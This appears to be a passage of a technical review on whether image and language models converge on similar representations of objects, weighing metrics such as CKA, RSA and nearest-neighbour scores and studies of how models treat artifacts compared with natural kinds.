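Huh and colleagues introduced this kind of large-scale comparison between image and language models. They used 1,024 Wikipedia items, set *k* to 10, and kept the highest score over all pairs of layers. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, and the image models included DINOv2, masked autoencoders, CLIP and classifiers trained on ImageNet labels.

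Agreement rose roughly linearly with the language model's quality, measured by how well it predicted ordinary web text. Better image models also agreed more with language models. CLIP agreed most, as one would expect from its training on captions, but further training on ImageNet labels reduced its agreement.

They preferred the neighbour score because CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They also argued that it may not matter exactly how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. This argument makes sense for artifacts too, because whether a chisel is closer to a giraffe or to a cloud has no bearing on whether a model has a category for chisels.

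The top score of 0.16 is about sixteen times chance, but fairly crude agreement would be enough to produce it. Suppose the images fall into sixteen equal groups of 64, and both models recover the groups but arrange the images within each group at random. Each image's ten neighbours then come from the same 63 candidates in both models, so the expected score is 10/63 ≈ 0.16. The real models may not work this way, but we can't rule it out from the score.

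Later researchers disagree about whether the trend has continued. Koepke and colleagues added 36 newer language models and found that agreement levelled off when they measured ability by tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* attributes much of the levelling off to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with DINOv3 was 0.46 on the Wikipedia items and 0.66 on images with careful human descriptions. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Clean descriptions are therefore better for testing artifacts, and they don't need to be long.

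### Model size, layer selection and calibration

Bigger models can get higher agreement scores even if they have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two causes.

CKA can be inflated when the vectors have many dimensions and there are relatively few items, because it counts directions in which two unrelated sets of vectors match by accident. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA under random pairing as √(*p*_A *p*_B)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of items and *p* is a model's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions across which its items are spread. With 1,024 items and effective dimensions of 100 and 400, unrelated models would average 200/1,023 ≈ 0.20. The neighbour score avoids this problem because its chance level depends only on *n* and the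 number of neighbours, *k*.

The other cause is the search over layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 40-layer models have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. The experimenter assigns the captions to the images at random, repeats the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers, and records the score. The same shuffle has to apply to every layer. After a few hundred shuffles, the experimenter finds the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed, counting the real score among them. The calibrated score is

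max(0, (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ)),

where *s* is the real score. A perfect score stays at 1, and anything a shuffle could easily have produced becomes 0. For example, suppose a small pair of models has a CKA of 0.25 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large pair has 0.35 with a threshold of 0.22. Both calibrated scores are 0.17, so the apparent advantage of the larger models was due to chance similarity.

The six-object example is small enough to work out every shuffle. The text model's neighbour sets depend only on the two groups of three, so the score depends only on which of ten equally likely ways a shuffle divides the six photographs into threes. One gives the observed 0.83, and the other nine give between 0.17 and 0.50. A random pairing would therefore score as high one time in ten, so the calibrated score at the 5% level is zero. Six objects are too few for this score to detect agreement between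 the models, however strong it is.

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of models on the Wikipedia items. Before calibration, linear CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language models' ranking by ability. After calibration, the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic rise in linear CKA with model size. The neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but found little evidence of convergence in the overall layout.

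Shi and colleagues showed that the negative half of this conclusion is shaky. The layers with the largest effective dimension tend to set the threshold for the best layer pair, even if the real agreement is between other layers. Calibration changed the rank correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85 for the LLaMA models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 for the Pythia models. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in all four families they tested. Convergence in the overall layout is therefore still an open question.

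How the vectors are prepared can reverse the trend with model size. At the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, CKA and the neighbour score both rose with model size when Shi and colleagues capped extreme values, as Huh and colleagues had done, but fell without the cap. An experimenter should settle these details before looking at the scores, and can avoid most of the layer problem by choosing the layers on a separate set of items.

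### Larger collections of images

Koepke and colleagues tested whether image and text models still agree on nearest neighbours when close alternatives are available. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and enlarged the collection from which the models drew neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 varied images, a chisel's ten nearest neighbours might include any tool, because there may be only twenty tools in the collection, whereas in a collection of millions all ten could be chisels.

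| | Neighbour score with 1,024 items | Neighbour score with 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| *k* = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Pairs of models from the same modality kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the task was still possible. Koepke and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car. With more images available, the image model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car. Both neighbours are good matches, but they differ. Long, detailed captions raised the scores between text and image models, but those scores still fell as the collections grew.

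The score stayed stable when *k* grew with the collection, at one neighbour for every hundred items. The sixteen-group example behaves the same way. With a million images, each group has 62,500, so the expected score is close to zero if *k* stays at 10 but is again 0.16 if *k* rises to 10,000.

To reach a score of 0.008 among 15 million images by the same mechanism, the models would have to share about 12,000 groups of 1,250 images each, which is much finer than a few broad groups. However, Koepke and colleagues report that the matches left in the largest collections were mostly near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as a crop shifted by a few pixels. The score is therefore weak evidence of fine agreement.

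Shi and colleagues object that enlarging the collection at a fixed *k* changes what is being measured, because the tenth neighbour is now much closer. They saw a similar fall on a different set of images, from 0.091 with 256 items to 0.0085 with 16,384. Agreement between pairs of image models also declined, but much more slowly, and agreement between language models that differed only in their random starting point hardly declined. The fall is therefore partly due to the change of scale, as they argue. But at the finer scale, which is the relevant one for an artifact test, image and text models agree less than models of the same modality do.

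Having many photographs per object can also lower the neighbour score. When Koepke and colleagues went from one image per caption to twelve, the score at *k* = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while RSA and CKA barely changed. An image's nearest neighbours were now other images with the same caption, but each caption appeared only once in the text data, so its nearest neighbours were different captions. Pairing all the THINGS photographs of an object with one description would therefore give a low score for a reason unrelated to the models' categories.

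### How high a score could be

It is fairer to compare the agreement between a text model and an image model with the same-modality ceiling, the agreement between two good models of one modality on the same items, than with a perfect score of 1, since even two good image models don't arrange photographs identically. On two collections with human-written captions, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* reports neighbour scores just above 0.3 between image and text models and around 0.5 within a modality. Jointly trained models don't make a good ceiling, because the image and text halves of CLIP agreed with each other less than the best separately trained pairs did.

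How close the models appear to the ceiling depends on the score. Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2 with twelve language models on ImageNet photographs, using captions of various lengths that Google's Gemini wrote from the images. CKA between image and text models reached 83–92% of the ceiling set by pairs of image models, but RSA reached 51–58%.

To find out why, they reduced each model's vectors to the few directions with the most variance and then added the others back. For DINOv2 and one of the language models, RSA peaked at 0.75 with only three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. Those three directions made up less than a third of the variance in either model but carried 80% of the weight in CKA, which is why agreement looked so much better under CKA. RSA peaked at three directions in nearly all of their comparisons with the twelve language models. Two models of the same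 modality agreed almost as well with all the directions as with a few, so the remaining directions weren't noise. Image models share a detailed arrangement with one another, and so do language models, but the two arrangements differ.

This is good evidence that the models agree broadly but disagree on details. It is complicated by the result within single ImageNet classes, where RSA reached 77–85% of the ceiling, a much higher share than over all the photographs together. The captions may explain this, since Gemini's long descriptions of each photograph included details such as pose and background. Two models could use those details to order photographs of chisels similarly without agreeing on how chisels differ from screwdrivers.

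Comparing classes with each other is more relevant to the question about artifacts. When Koepke and colleagues averaged the photographs in each class, RSA between image and text models was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models. But ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs. If thirty of the classes are hand tools, only 435 of those pairs, fewer than one in a thousand, compare one tool with another. Two models could rank the similarities between tools in opposite orders, and the overall score would hardly change.

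### Shared relations and shared distances

Two models might agree that the mallet is among the hammer's neighbours but disagree about how close it is. Gröger and colleagues found this pattern for near neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing the neighbour score with CKA confuses two differences. CKA is global rather than local, and it measures how strongly items are related rather than which items are related.

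To separate these, they needed a global score that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every item to every other, directly or through other items. A tree for *n* items has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. Each of the same 204 pairs of models scored above chance after calibration, and agreement generally rose with model size, as it did for the neighbour score.

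Then they gave each shared relation less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length. The weight is

exp(−|log *d*_A − log *d*_B| / *t*),

where *d*_A and *d*_B are the two distances on a common scale and a smaller *t* is stricter. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for *t* = 1, 0.39 for *t* = 0.1 and almost nothing for *t* = 0.01. The average neighbour score kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its value at these settings. The tree score fell at nearly the same rate, and the rise with model size flattened for both. You and colleagues concluded that models converge on relations at both scales and much less on distances.

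The evidence for local agreement is convincing, but spanning trees are weaker evidence of global agreement than they seem. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links make up about 88% of the links that image and text models share.

The same thing happens with the six objects. The text model's tree links hammer to screwdriver, hammer to mallet, mug to kettle, mug to bowl, and screwdriver to kettle. The image model's tree links hammer to mallet, mallet to screwdriver, mug to bowl, mug to kettle, and mallet to bowl. The trees share three of their five links, all between nearest neighbours. Each tree needs one link between the tools and the kitchen items, and that link differs between the two models.

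Shi and colleagues also tested whether the two models' distances differ only because one model stretches the other's distances without changing their order. They fitted a straight line between the two sets of distances, then the best curve that preserved order. The curve explained only about a tenth of a percent more of the discrepancy than the line, so the models also differ in which pairs they place closer together.

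For artifact categories, whether the models match on which objects are closer together matters more than whether they match on exact distances. If both models place chisels with other chisels and apart from screwdrivers, it makes little difference that one puts the two groups twice as far apart. Two models can therefore share a category even if their CKA is low. Differences in the order of the distances are more serious, especially if they change which tools are closest to each other.

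### Scoring within the artifact domain

One broad split can inflate the neighbour score, just as it can inflate a correlation in the earlier example with tools and reptiles. Suppose a test set has 30 tools and 30 animals, and two models both separate the tools from the animals perfectly but agree on nothing else. With *k* = 10, each item's neighbours in each model are a random ten of the other 29 items in its category, so the expected neighbour score is 10/29 ≈ 0.34. That is twice the chance level of 10/59 ≈ 0.17 and more than double Huh and colleagues' best result.

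Scoring the tools alone avoids this, but each score needs its own adjustment. Neighbours should come only from the tools, and RSA should use only pairs of tools. For CKA, the experimenter has to centre the tables again after removing the animals, because otherwise the large difference between tools and animals still affects the entries. The ceiling also has to be calculated on the same tools, using two image models and two text models. The natural kinds need to be scored alone too, with the same adjustments.

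An experimenter who wants to keep a mixed set can change the shuffle instead. Gröger and colleagues warn that their calibration assumes interchangeable items, and that grouped items require shuffles that preserve the groups. Here that means swapping a tool's text only with another tool's, and an animal's only with another animal's. The shuffled scores then include any agreement that comes from separating tools from animals, so only a higher unshuffled score is evidence that the models also agree on differences within each group.

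With *k* = 1, the models agree on the nearest neighbour of three of the six objects (the mallet, the bowl and the kettle), for a score of 0.50 against an ordinary chance level of 0.20. But in both models, every object's nearest neighbour belongs to its own group, which leaves only two candidates for each object. Shuffling within the groups therefore also gives an average of exactly 0.50, so the models agree on nearest neighbours no better than two models that encoded only the groups.

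A test restricted to tools doesn't need thousands of objects. With 40 tools and *k* = 5, the chance score is 5/39 ≈ 0.13. If the tools were independent, a random pairing would exceed about 0.17 only one time in twenty. The true threshold is probably somewhat higher, because when a chisel is close to a gouge, the gouge is also close to the chisel. The experimenter should therefore find the threshold by shuffling the pairings. Smaller subgroups are harder to test because chance is higher and the score varies more. With eight cutting tools and *k* = 2, the chance score is 0.29, and the score varies a lot from one shuffle to the next.

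The photographs can still distort a score computed only among tools. A study by He and colleagues measured agreement by how well a linear map could predict one model's vectors from the other's, and tested how altering the images affected it. Converting them to greyscale or rotating them by 15 degrees did not noticeably lower agreement. Removing the background lowered it, and keeping only the background lowered it further. Some of the agreement on ordinary photographs therefore comes from an object's surroundings, so an experimenter should score the tools both in their usual settings and on plain backgrounds.

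## Results for artifacts compared with natural kinds

Four studies compared text and image models by object class, and each reports an overall result for artifacts and natural kinds together. They include *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, by Ross Murphy and Gabriel Brostow (2026), and the study by Shang and colleagues (2026). *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) and *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019) used older and weaker models. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues looked for the right word for a set of photographs in the 2023 study, and Roads and Love asked in the 2019 study whether a learner could match concepts from text and images without any paired examples.

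| Study | Object classes | How separate the images were from language |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and Brostow | 120 ImageNet test classes | Classifiers trained on class labels but no text |
| Shang and colleagues | Thousands of ImageNet-22k classes | A mixture of models trained with captions, with labels and with neither |
| Li and colleagues | 5,942 ImageNet classes outside the usual 1,000 | Two families of models trained on labels, one on images alone |
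| Roads and Love | 434 concepts | Main image data derived from labels on photographs |

All four tested both artifacts and natural kinds. Of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1k, 398 are animals and a little over 500 are artifacts, so artifacts probably have a large influence on ImageNet results.

### Carrying a word's direction into an image classifier

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score as the possible next word. The score depends on the inner product of the model's last vector with a fixed readout vector *u* for the word. Murphy and Brostow looked for the direction in an earlier layer that raises a given word's score fastest. They calculated how much each entry of the last vector changes for a tiny change in each entry of the earlier one, and averaged the results over 256 passages from Wikipedia. This gives a table J, the average Jacobian, and the word's steering direction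 is

*v* = Jᵀ*u*.

An image classifier has a readout vector for each class, so the same calculation gives a direction for each one. These classifiers had processed no text. Their training labels were only numbers, and Murphy and Brostow attached the names afterwards.

To use a language model's "hammer" direction in an image classifier, the researchers first had to map one model's vectors onto the other's. They took nearly 600 class names, found each one's direction in both models, and computed the single rotation (reflections allowed) that best aligned the two sets of directions. They left out the 120 test classes and their WordNet neighbours, so success on a test class couldn't come from fitting the rotation to it. They then added the rotated direction to every patch of 500 photographs and measured how much the target class's score rose relative to the other classes.

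The score rose in all 437 pairings of 19 classifiers with 23 language models, by 3.10 nats on average. A nat is a unit of log odds, so this multiplies the target's odds against a typical other class by about 22. A rotation fitted to shuffled names gave only 0.06 nats. The classifier's own direction for the class gave 13.5 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 730,000. The direction borrowed from the language model therefore had 23% of its effect in log odds, but a much smaller share in odds. A more flexible linear map did only slightly better than the rotation, at 3.68 nats. In reverse, directions from the classifiers raised the log odds of class names in the language models by 3.11 nats, or 20% of the effect of the language models' own directions.

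This is good evidence that classifiers and language models arrange object classes in partly similar ways, but weaker evidence that they agree on how similar artifacts differ from each other. About two-thirds of the rise was shared by the target's siblings, the classes with the same parent in WordNet. WordNet lists both hammers and screwdrivers as hand tools, so a borrowed "hammer" direction would probably raise the score for screwdrivers too. The part specific to the target was 0.96 nats, which multiplies its odds against its siblings by about 2.6. The target scored higher than all its siblings in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. That chance level means targets typically had only two or three siblings, so 47% is a modest success rate.

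The 47% is not split by domain, so there could be a large difference between natural kinds and artifacts. If half of these tests involved artifacts, the 47% could be an average of 65% for natural kinds and 29% for artifacts, and the borrowed directions would then be useless for telling one tool from another. The two figures could also be reversed, or both could be 47%.

Murphy and Brostow got more dramatic results with Qwen3-VL, a model trained on images and text together. They took a picture made of two dog photographs and added a rotated "elephant minus dog" direction to one half. Across this and similar pairs of objects, the model's answers placed the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests. The rotated directions also changed its answers about whether the object was alive, had legs or wheels, or could fly. This shows that the directions carry more than a name, but joint training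 could have linked the name to these other properties.

### How much the agreement depends on labels

Murphy and Brostow also tested 14 self-supervised DINOv2 and DINOv3 models to see whether labels were necessary. They added a linear classifier to each model so that every class had a readout vector. They then compared both kinds of image model with the language models on 161 class names. The table gives neighbour scores for *k* = 10, adjusted so that chance performance scores zero.

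| Image models | Agreement of ordinary vectors | Agreement of steering directions |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers trained on labels | 0.227 | 0.245 |
| Self-supervised models with an added classifier | 0.215 | 0.140 |
| The same self-supervised models with randomized layers | not given | 0.174 |

The results for the ordinary vectors are encouraging for the redundancy argument. Models trained without labels matched language models on which classes are neighbours nearly as well as the classifiers did. The 161 class names were all single tokens in every language model, which excludes most of ImageNet's many dog breeds. More than half of the names were therefore probably artifacts, so the score is unlikely to come only from animals.

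For steering directions, however, the self-supervised models did worse than copies of themselves with random internal layers, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. Training towards human classes may create the shared steering directions, or one added linear layer may be a poor way to find them. Results from V-JEPA 2, a self-supervised video model, give some support to the second explanation. Meta had added a more complex classifier to the model, trained on 174 kinds of object manipulation. With this classifier, the model's steering directions agreed with those of supervised video models as closely as the supervised models' directions agreed with one another. But the classifier also learned from human labels, and this comparison didn't involve language models.

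For the classifiers trained on labels, Murphy and Brostow also shuffled the class names within categories. This gave a score of 0.068, well below the scores of 0.227 and 0.245 with the correct names. The models therefore also agree on some differences within categories, but Murphy and Brostow report this check only for all the categories together.

Li and colleagues found that training on labels had a moderate effect in older models. They represented each class by the average vector of its photographs, and each word by its average vector across sentences from Wikipedia. They fitted a rotation on 70% of the classes, then used it to find the nearest words for the remaining classes. ResNet-152, which was trained on labels, did best. When it was paired with the language model OPT-30B, the correct word was among the nearest 100 out of 79,059 for 64% of classes. A masked autoencoder (MAE) trained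 without labels reached about 55% with the same language model. All the baselines were below 1%.

Labels therefore seem helpful but not essential, although the two image models also differ in architecture. The standard of success was fairly loose. Li and colleagues say the nearest 100 words correspond roughly to a broad class of meanings, and even their best pair of models ranked the correct word first only about one time in twenty.

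Captions can distort the comparison more than labels do. Murphy and Brostow found that in CLIP and similar models, image encoders with random weights agreed with one another about as well as trained ones did when combined with the trained text encoder. Nearly all of the agreement in steering directions came from the text side.

### Agreement on how related concepts differ

The measure that Shang and colleagues used, which compares the directions between items, comes closer to testing whether two models represent the difference between hammers and screwdrivers similarly. For averages over ImageNet classes, agreement was 0.49 between vision and language models, about two-thirds of the 0.73 between vision models. Agreement between language models was 0.91.

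In one respect this is better evidence of detailed agreement than CKA, because Shang and colleagues kept up to 500 directions from each model and rescaled them to have equal variance before comparing the models. A broad division, such as the one between animals and artifacts, therefore couldn't dominate the score just by having a large variance.

However, they chose 10,000 pairs of concepts at random, so very few pairs would compare one hand tool with another. The average also includes CLIP and other models trained on captions, so even the overall figure isn't a result for vision-only models.

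Shang and colleagues also studied how specific concepts relate to general ones within a single model. If *p* is the vector for a parent concept, such as "tool", and *c* is the vector for a child, such as "hammer", they found on average that:

- the cosine between *c* and *p* is about 0.72, so the child keeps much of the parent's direction;
- the difference *c* − *p* is roughly at right angles to *p*;
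- the differences for two siblings have a cosine of about −0.30, so they point somewhat away from each other.

If these averages held for hammers and screwdrivers, the part of each tool's vector that distinguishes it from tools in general would be almost as large as the part it shares with them, and the cosine between the two vectors would be about 0.37. This pattern would be consistent with models representing both the broad category and the distinctions within it.

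Some of it may follow from arithmetic, though. Suppose a parent's vector is the average of its *n* children's vectors. The children's differences from it then sum to zero, so their average inner product with the parent is zero. If the differences are equally long, their average cosine with one another is −1/(*n* − 1), or −0.33 for four children. The vectors in the experiment were averages over each class's members, so a parent could easily lie near the average of its children even if the model had learned nothing about the hierarchy.

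For artifact categories, comparing the direction from "hammer" to "screwdriver" across text and image models would be more useful, with the direction from "sparrow" to "finch" as a control. Shang and colleagues suggest sampling sibling concepts as a possible next step.

### Ambiguous words and varied photographs

A difference between tools and birds could also come from their names. Li and colleagues examined which words were hardest to match with photographs. The table gives the share of successful matches with OPT-30B for words at the two extremes of each property.

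| Property | ResNet-152, trained on labels | MAE, trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| One meaning / four or more | 57.2% / 25.4% | 47.4% / 19.9% |
| Rare word / common word | 64.0% / 24.7% | 55.2% / 24.5% |
| Similar contexts / varied contexts | 67.6% / 43.7% | 60.4% / 35.6% |
| Similar photographs / varied photographs | 70.5% / 58.4% | 56.7% / 54.3% |

"Common" means among the 10,000 most frequent words or phrases in Wikipedia, and "rare" means outside the top 100,000. Rare words did better even though a language model has fewer examples of them. This is probably because common words tend to have more meanings, and averaging over many sentences blends those meanings together.

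These effects could easily be mistaken for a difference between artifacts and natural kinds. Suppose every bird name in a test has one meaning, but half the tool names have one meaning and half have four or more. Using the MAE results, we would expect 47% success for birds and only 34% for tools, even if the models represented both equally well. Matching the names for frequency wouldn't necessarily remove this gap, so the experimenter should also match them for number of meanings.

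The individual errors show two other problems. For photographs of a carabiner, the metal clip that climbers use, the nearest words were "clamp", "wrench", "screwdriver" and "socket wrench", with the correct word fifth. The models matched the photographs to metal hardware but not to the particular object. For a royal palm, the nearest words included "palais", "palatines" and "palazzo", which resemble "palm" in spelling but not in meaning. Li and colleagues chose which examples to print, and these are only two of them, but the royal palm errors suggest that spelling can interfere with matching for natural kinds as well as for artifacts.

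### Matching concepts without paired examples

Fitting a rotation requires some correct pairs, such as photographs of saws paired with the word "saw". If a learner could match images of hammers with the word "hammer" without any such pairs, that would be much stronger evidence that the two channels contain the same structure.

Roads and Love examined whether there is enough information to match concepts in text with those in images. They tried many possible matchings and calculated RSA for each. With 434 concepts, more accurate matchings almost always had higher RSA. The rank correlation between accuracy and RSA across the sampled matchings was 0.99, compared with 0.96 for 100 concepts, 0.67 for 30 and only 0.16 for ten. Small sets have too little structure to make each concept's position distinctive.

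Roads and Love knew the correct matching in advance and didn't search for it. Even ten concepts have 3,628,800 possible matchings, and 434 have far too many to check.

Their main image data are also a poor substitute for a vision-only model. They counted how often labels occurred together in about 9 million annotated photographs, and computed each concept's vector from those counts. A corkscrew would be close to a bottle in these data because annotators had marked both in the same pictures, regardless of what the two objects looked like. They repeated the analysis with DeepCluster, a method that learns from pixels without labels, and still found that the correct matching scored better than most incorrect ones. That result is more relevant to redundancy, although it doesn't separate artifacts from natural kinds either.

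A check by Roads and Love suggests that a test restricted to tools would be hard. Using birds, fruits and musical instruments, they swapped two concepts in an otherwise correct matching. Swapping concepts from different groups, such as a pear and a violin, lowered RSA by 1.31% on average, while swapping concepts within a group, such as a pear and an apple, lowered it by only 0.16%. Unfortunately, they averaged over the three groups and gave no separate figure for musical instruments, the only artifacts among them. A tools-only test would have to rely on the smaller within-group differences, and would have fewer concepts to work with.

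Li and colleagues later tried several existing algorithms for matching without pairs, and all failed. When the algorithms started from a partly corrupted version of the correct rotation, they could recover it up to a point, which suggests that the search was at least part of the problem. Dominik Schnaus, Nikita Araslanov and Daniel Cremers revisited matching without paired data in *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025). For artifacts, a successful match would be strong evidence of shared structure, but a failure might only mean that the algorithm had searched badly.

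### Signs of a difference between animals and artifacts

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) report results by category in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, but for a jointly trained model, Gemma 3 4B. They took the model's vector for a word and subtracted the average vector for 100 other words. Then they adjusted a plain grey image over 600 steps until its vector in the same layer pointed in a similar direction, and asked GPT-5 to name what the image showed. If GPT-5 answered correctly, the word's vector must have contained visual information about the object.

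Animals were the only category that GPT-5 recognized reliably without a hint. It correctly named about 45% of animals and 25% of physical objects in images made from layers 1 and 5. For layer 10, it named 40% of objects. Many of the correctly named object images contained a written description of the object instead of a picture, so they are better evidence that the model can read than that it associates the word "kettle" with the shape of a kettle.

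These results don't show that artifacts are less redundantly encoded. Wybitul and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to their method of making images, which used the same settings for every category. A failed image may mean only that the optimization didn't find a good one. They also tested just ten animals and ten objects, so the gap between 45% and 25% amounts to two concepts. Two of the objects, Jupiter and a tree, weren't artifacts. Some of the animals, such as the octopus, giraffe and elephant, are probably easier to recognize in a crude picture than an object like the key.

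*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) gives a different reason to expect trouble with artifacts. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues asked people to choose the odd one out of three photographs, and checked how often image models made the same choice, where guessing would give 33%. Some questions used objects from broadly different categories, some used similar objects from one category, and others tested the boundary between classes. The researchers then trained the models further to imitate human judgments.

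| Type of question | Agreement among people | Image models before extra training | Image models after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| Similar objects in one category | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| Boundaries between classes | 89% | 70–94% | up to 93% |

The models were good at recognizing which photographs belonged to the same class, but much worse at judging which classes belonged together. One model trained on labels placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar colour, texture or background. An image model could therefore recognize hammers well and still fail to group them with saws as tools. Text may do more than images to establish the broader category, because writers call both "tools".

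This seems to conflict with the finding by Koepke and colleagues that image and text models agree on broad categories and disagree within them, but the two studies measured different things. Koepke and colleagues compared models with each other on large sets of photographs, whereas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared models with people on questions chosen to be hard at each level. Text and image models could share a rough division into animals and artifacts and still differ from people about whether a dog is more like a fish or a chair.

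The models with extra training match people better, but they are a poor choice for testing redundancy because they learned from human judgments about the THINGS objects. If such a model grouped animals more tightly than tools, the difference might come from those judgments.

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studied language models and multimodal models using the same 1,854 THINGS objects. The researchers collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from the models and described each object by its values on 66 dimensions that predicted those choices. The resulting groups resembled the ones people form, and the researchers could interpret the individual dimensions. This is good evidence that models trained partly or wholly on text can reproduce much of the human arrangement of objects, but weaker evidence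 that text and images encode that arrangement separately, because the multimodal models learned from both and the study built the arrangement from the models' answers.

Du and colleagues call all 1,854 items "natural objects", but the collection includes many tools and vehicles, so their overall result isn't about natural kinds alone. They also found that the models' arrangement of the items corresponded to activity in several brain regions. The regions they name are best known for responding to bodies, places and faces, so the match is weak evidence about artifacts such as hammers and corkscrews.

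## Separating what an object is for from how it looks

Hammers look alike mostly because they do the same job. Driving a nail takes a hard, heavy head and a handle long enough to swing, so anyone who sorts tools by shape will put most hammers together without knowing what they are for. Writers also describe that shape, so a text model could group hammers by those descriptions while an image model grouped them by outline. The two models would agree even if neither had any information about driving nails. The class-level agreement in earlier studies doesn't rule this out.

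Agreement of this kind would still be evidence of redundancy, but only for shape, so the experimenter needs to know whether each model encodes use as well. (Whether use also settles what kind of thing an object is, as some philosophers hold, makes no difference to this test.)

### Why it is hard to subtract shape

Suppose that across all pairs of tools, similarity in form and similarity in use have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose also that a text model's similarities and an image model's similarities each correlate with form at 0.7, and are related to use only through form. If form is also the only connection between the two models, their similarities will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and each model's similarities will correlate with use at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Both figures could be mistaken for evidence that the models encode what tools are for.

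The obvious remedy is a partial correlation, which estimates how far a model M follows use U once form F is accounted for:

(*r*_MU − *r*_MF *r*_FU) / √((1 − *r*_MF²)(1 − *r*_FU²)).

In this example the numerator is 0.56 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0, which is correct. But the method requires a nearly perfect measure of form. If the experimenter's measure correlates at 0.9 with the form that the models actually track, the partial correlation is about 0.20, and a model with no information about use appears to have some. People's ratings of shape are unlikely to correlate with that form much more strongly than 0.9.

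### Objects whose form and use come apart

It is safer to choose objects for which form and use predict different groupings.

| Comparison | Example | Grouping by form | Grouping by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same use, different form | Stapler and paper clip | Apart | Together |
| Same form, different use | Rolling pin and police baton | Together | Apart |
| Look-alike | Mug shaped like a cow | With cows | With mugs |

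These comparisons have their own problem because objects with the same use often appear in the same places. A model could group staplers and paper clips just because both lie on desks. A hole punch can help rule this out. Like a stapler, it is a hinged metal device about the size of a hand, and people keep it in the same offices, but it doesn't hold pages together. If a model places the paper clip closer to the stapler than to the hole punch, and does the same in many similar sets, neither form nor setting is a likely explanation.

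Rolling pins and batons raise the opposite difficulty. A plain wooden cylinder on a white background may not show whether it was made for rolling dough or for crowd control, in which case no image model could tell. Flour on the table would be a clue, but a model that succeeds only with photographs like that is inferring the object's use from the scene rather than from its form.

Image generators can now also produce "visual anagrams", single images that people interpret quite differently depending on their orientation. *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images* (Boger and Firestone, 2026) used them to vary whether an object seemed alive while keeping nearly all lower-level visual features the same. An experimenter could try to make a picture that looks like a ladle one way up and a mallet the other. This would rule out explanations based on colour or texture, but not overall shape, because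 the viewer still sees a ladle's outline in one case and a mallet's in the other.

### The mug shaped like a cow

*The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy* (Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019), the best-known experiment with look-alikes, compared animals, ordinary objects, and objects made to look like animals. Neural networks predicted people's judgments of whether these were animate. But in the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that helps people recognize objects, the look-alikes produced activity similar to that for real animals and different from that for other objects of their own category. A model's match with human visual cortex is therefore weak evidence that the model groups mugs by use.

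In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) used 99 photographs, 33 of each type, to look for the reason. They scaled each network's distances to an average of 1.

| Network | Look-alikes to animals | Look-alikes to ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet labels | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| The same network, retrained to count look-alikes as animals | 0.53 | 1.47 |
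| The same network, retrained to count look-alikes as objects | 1.70 | 0.37 |
| CLIP | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The label-trained network grouped the cow mug with the mugs. Networks of this type rely heavily on texture, but a version trained to depend less on it gave almost the same distances (1.17 and 0.81). This suggests that the network was responding to shape and not just to glazed surfaces.

The retrained networks are more informative for the redundancy argument because Duyck and colleagues retrained only the last two layers, so the earlier layers must already have carried enough information to support either grouping. The photographs support both groupings, and the training goal determines which one dominates the distances between the network's representations. A vision-only model that put the cow mug with cows could still contain the information needed to group it with mugs.

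Captions also affect the result. CLIP placed look-alikes exactly halfway, and a captioning system built on it described the cow mug as a coffee cup with a cow on it. The system clearly recognized four of the nine look-alikes from the 2019 study as objects made to resemble animals. The closest Duyck and colleagues came to a vision-only test was a network trained with a contrastive method, which learns by comparing images. That network didn't group the look-alikes with animals either.

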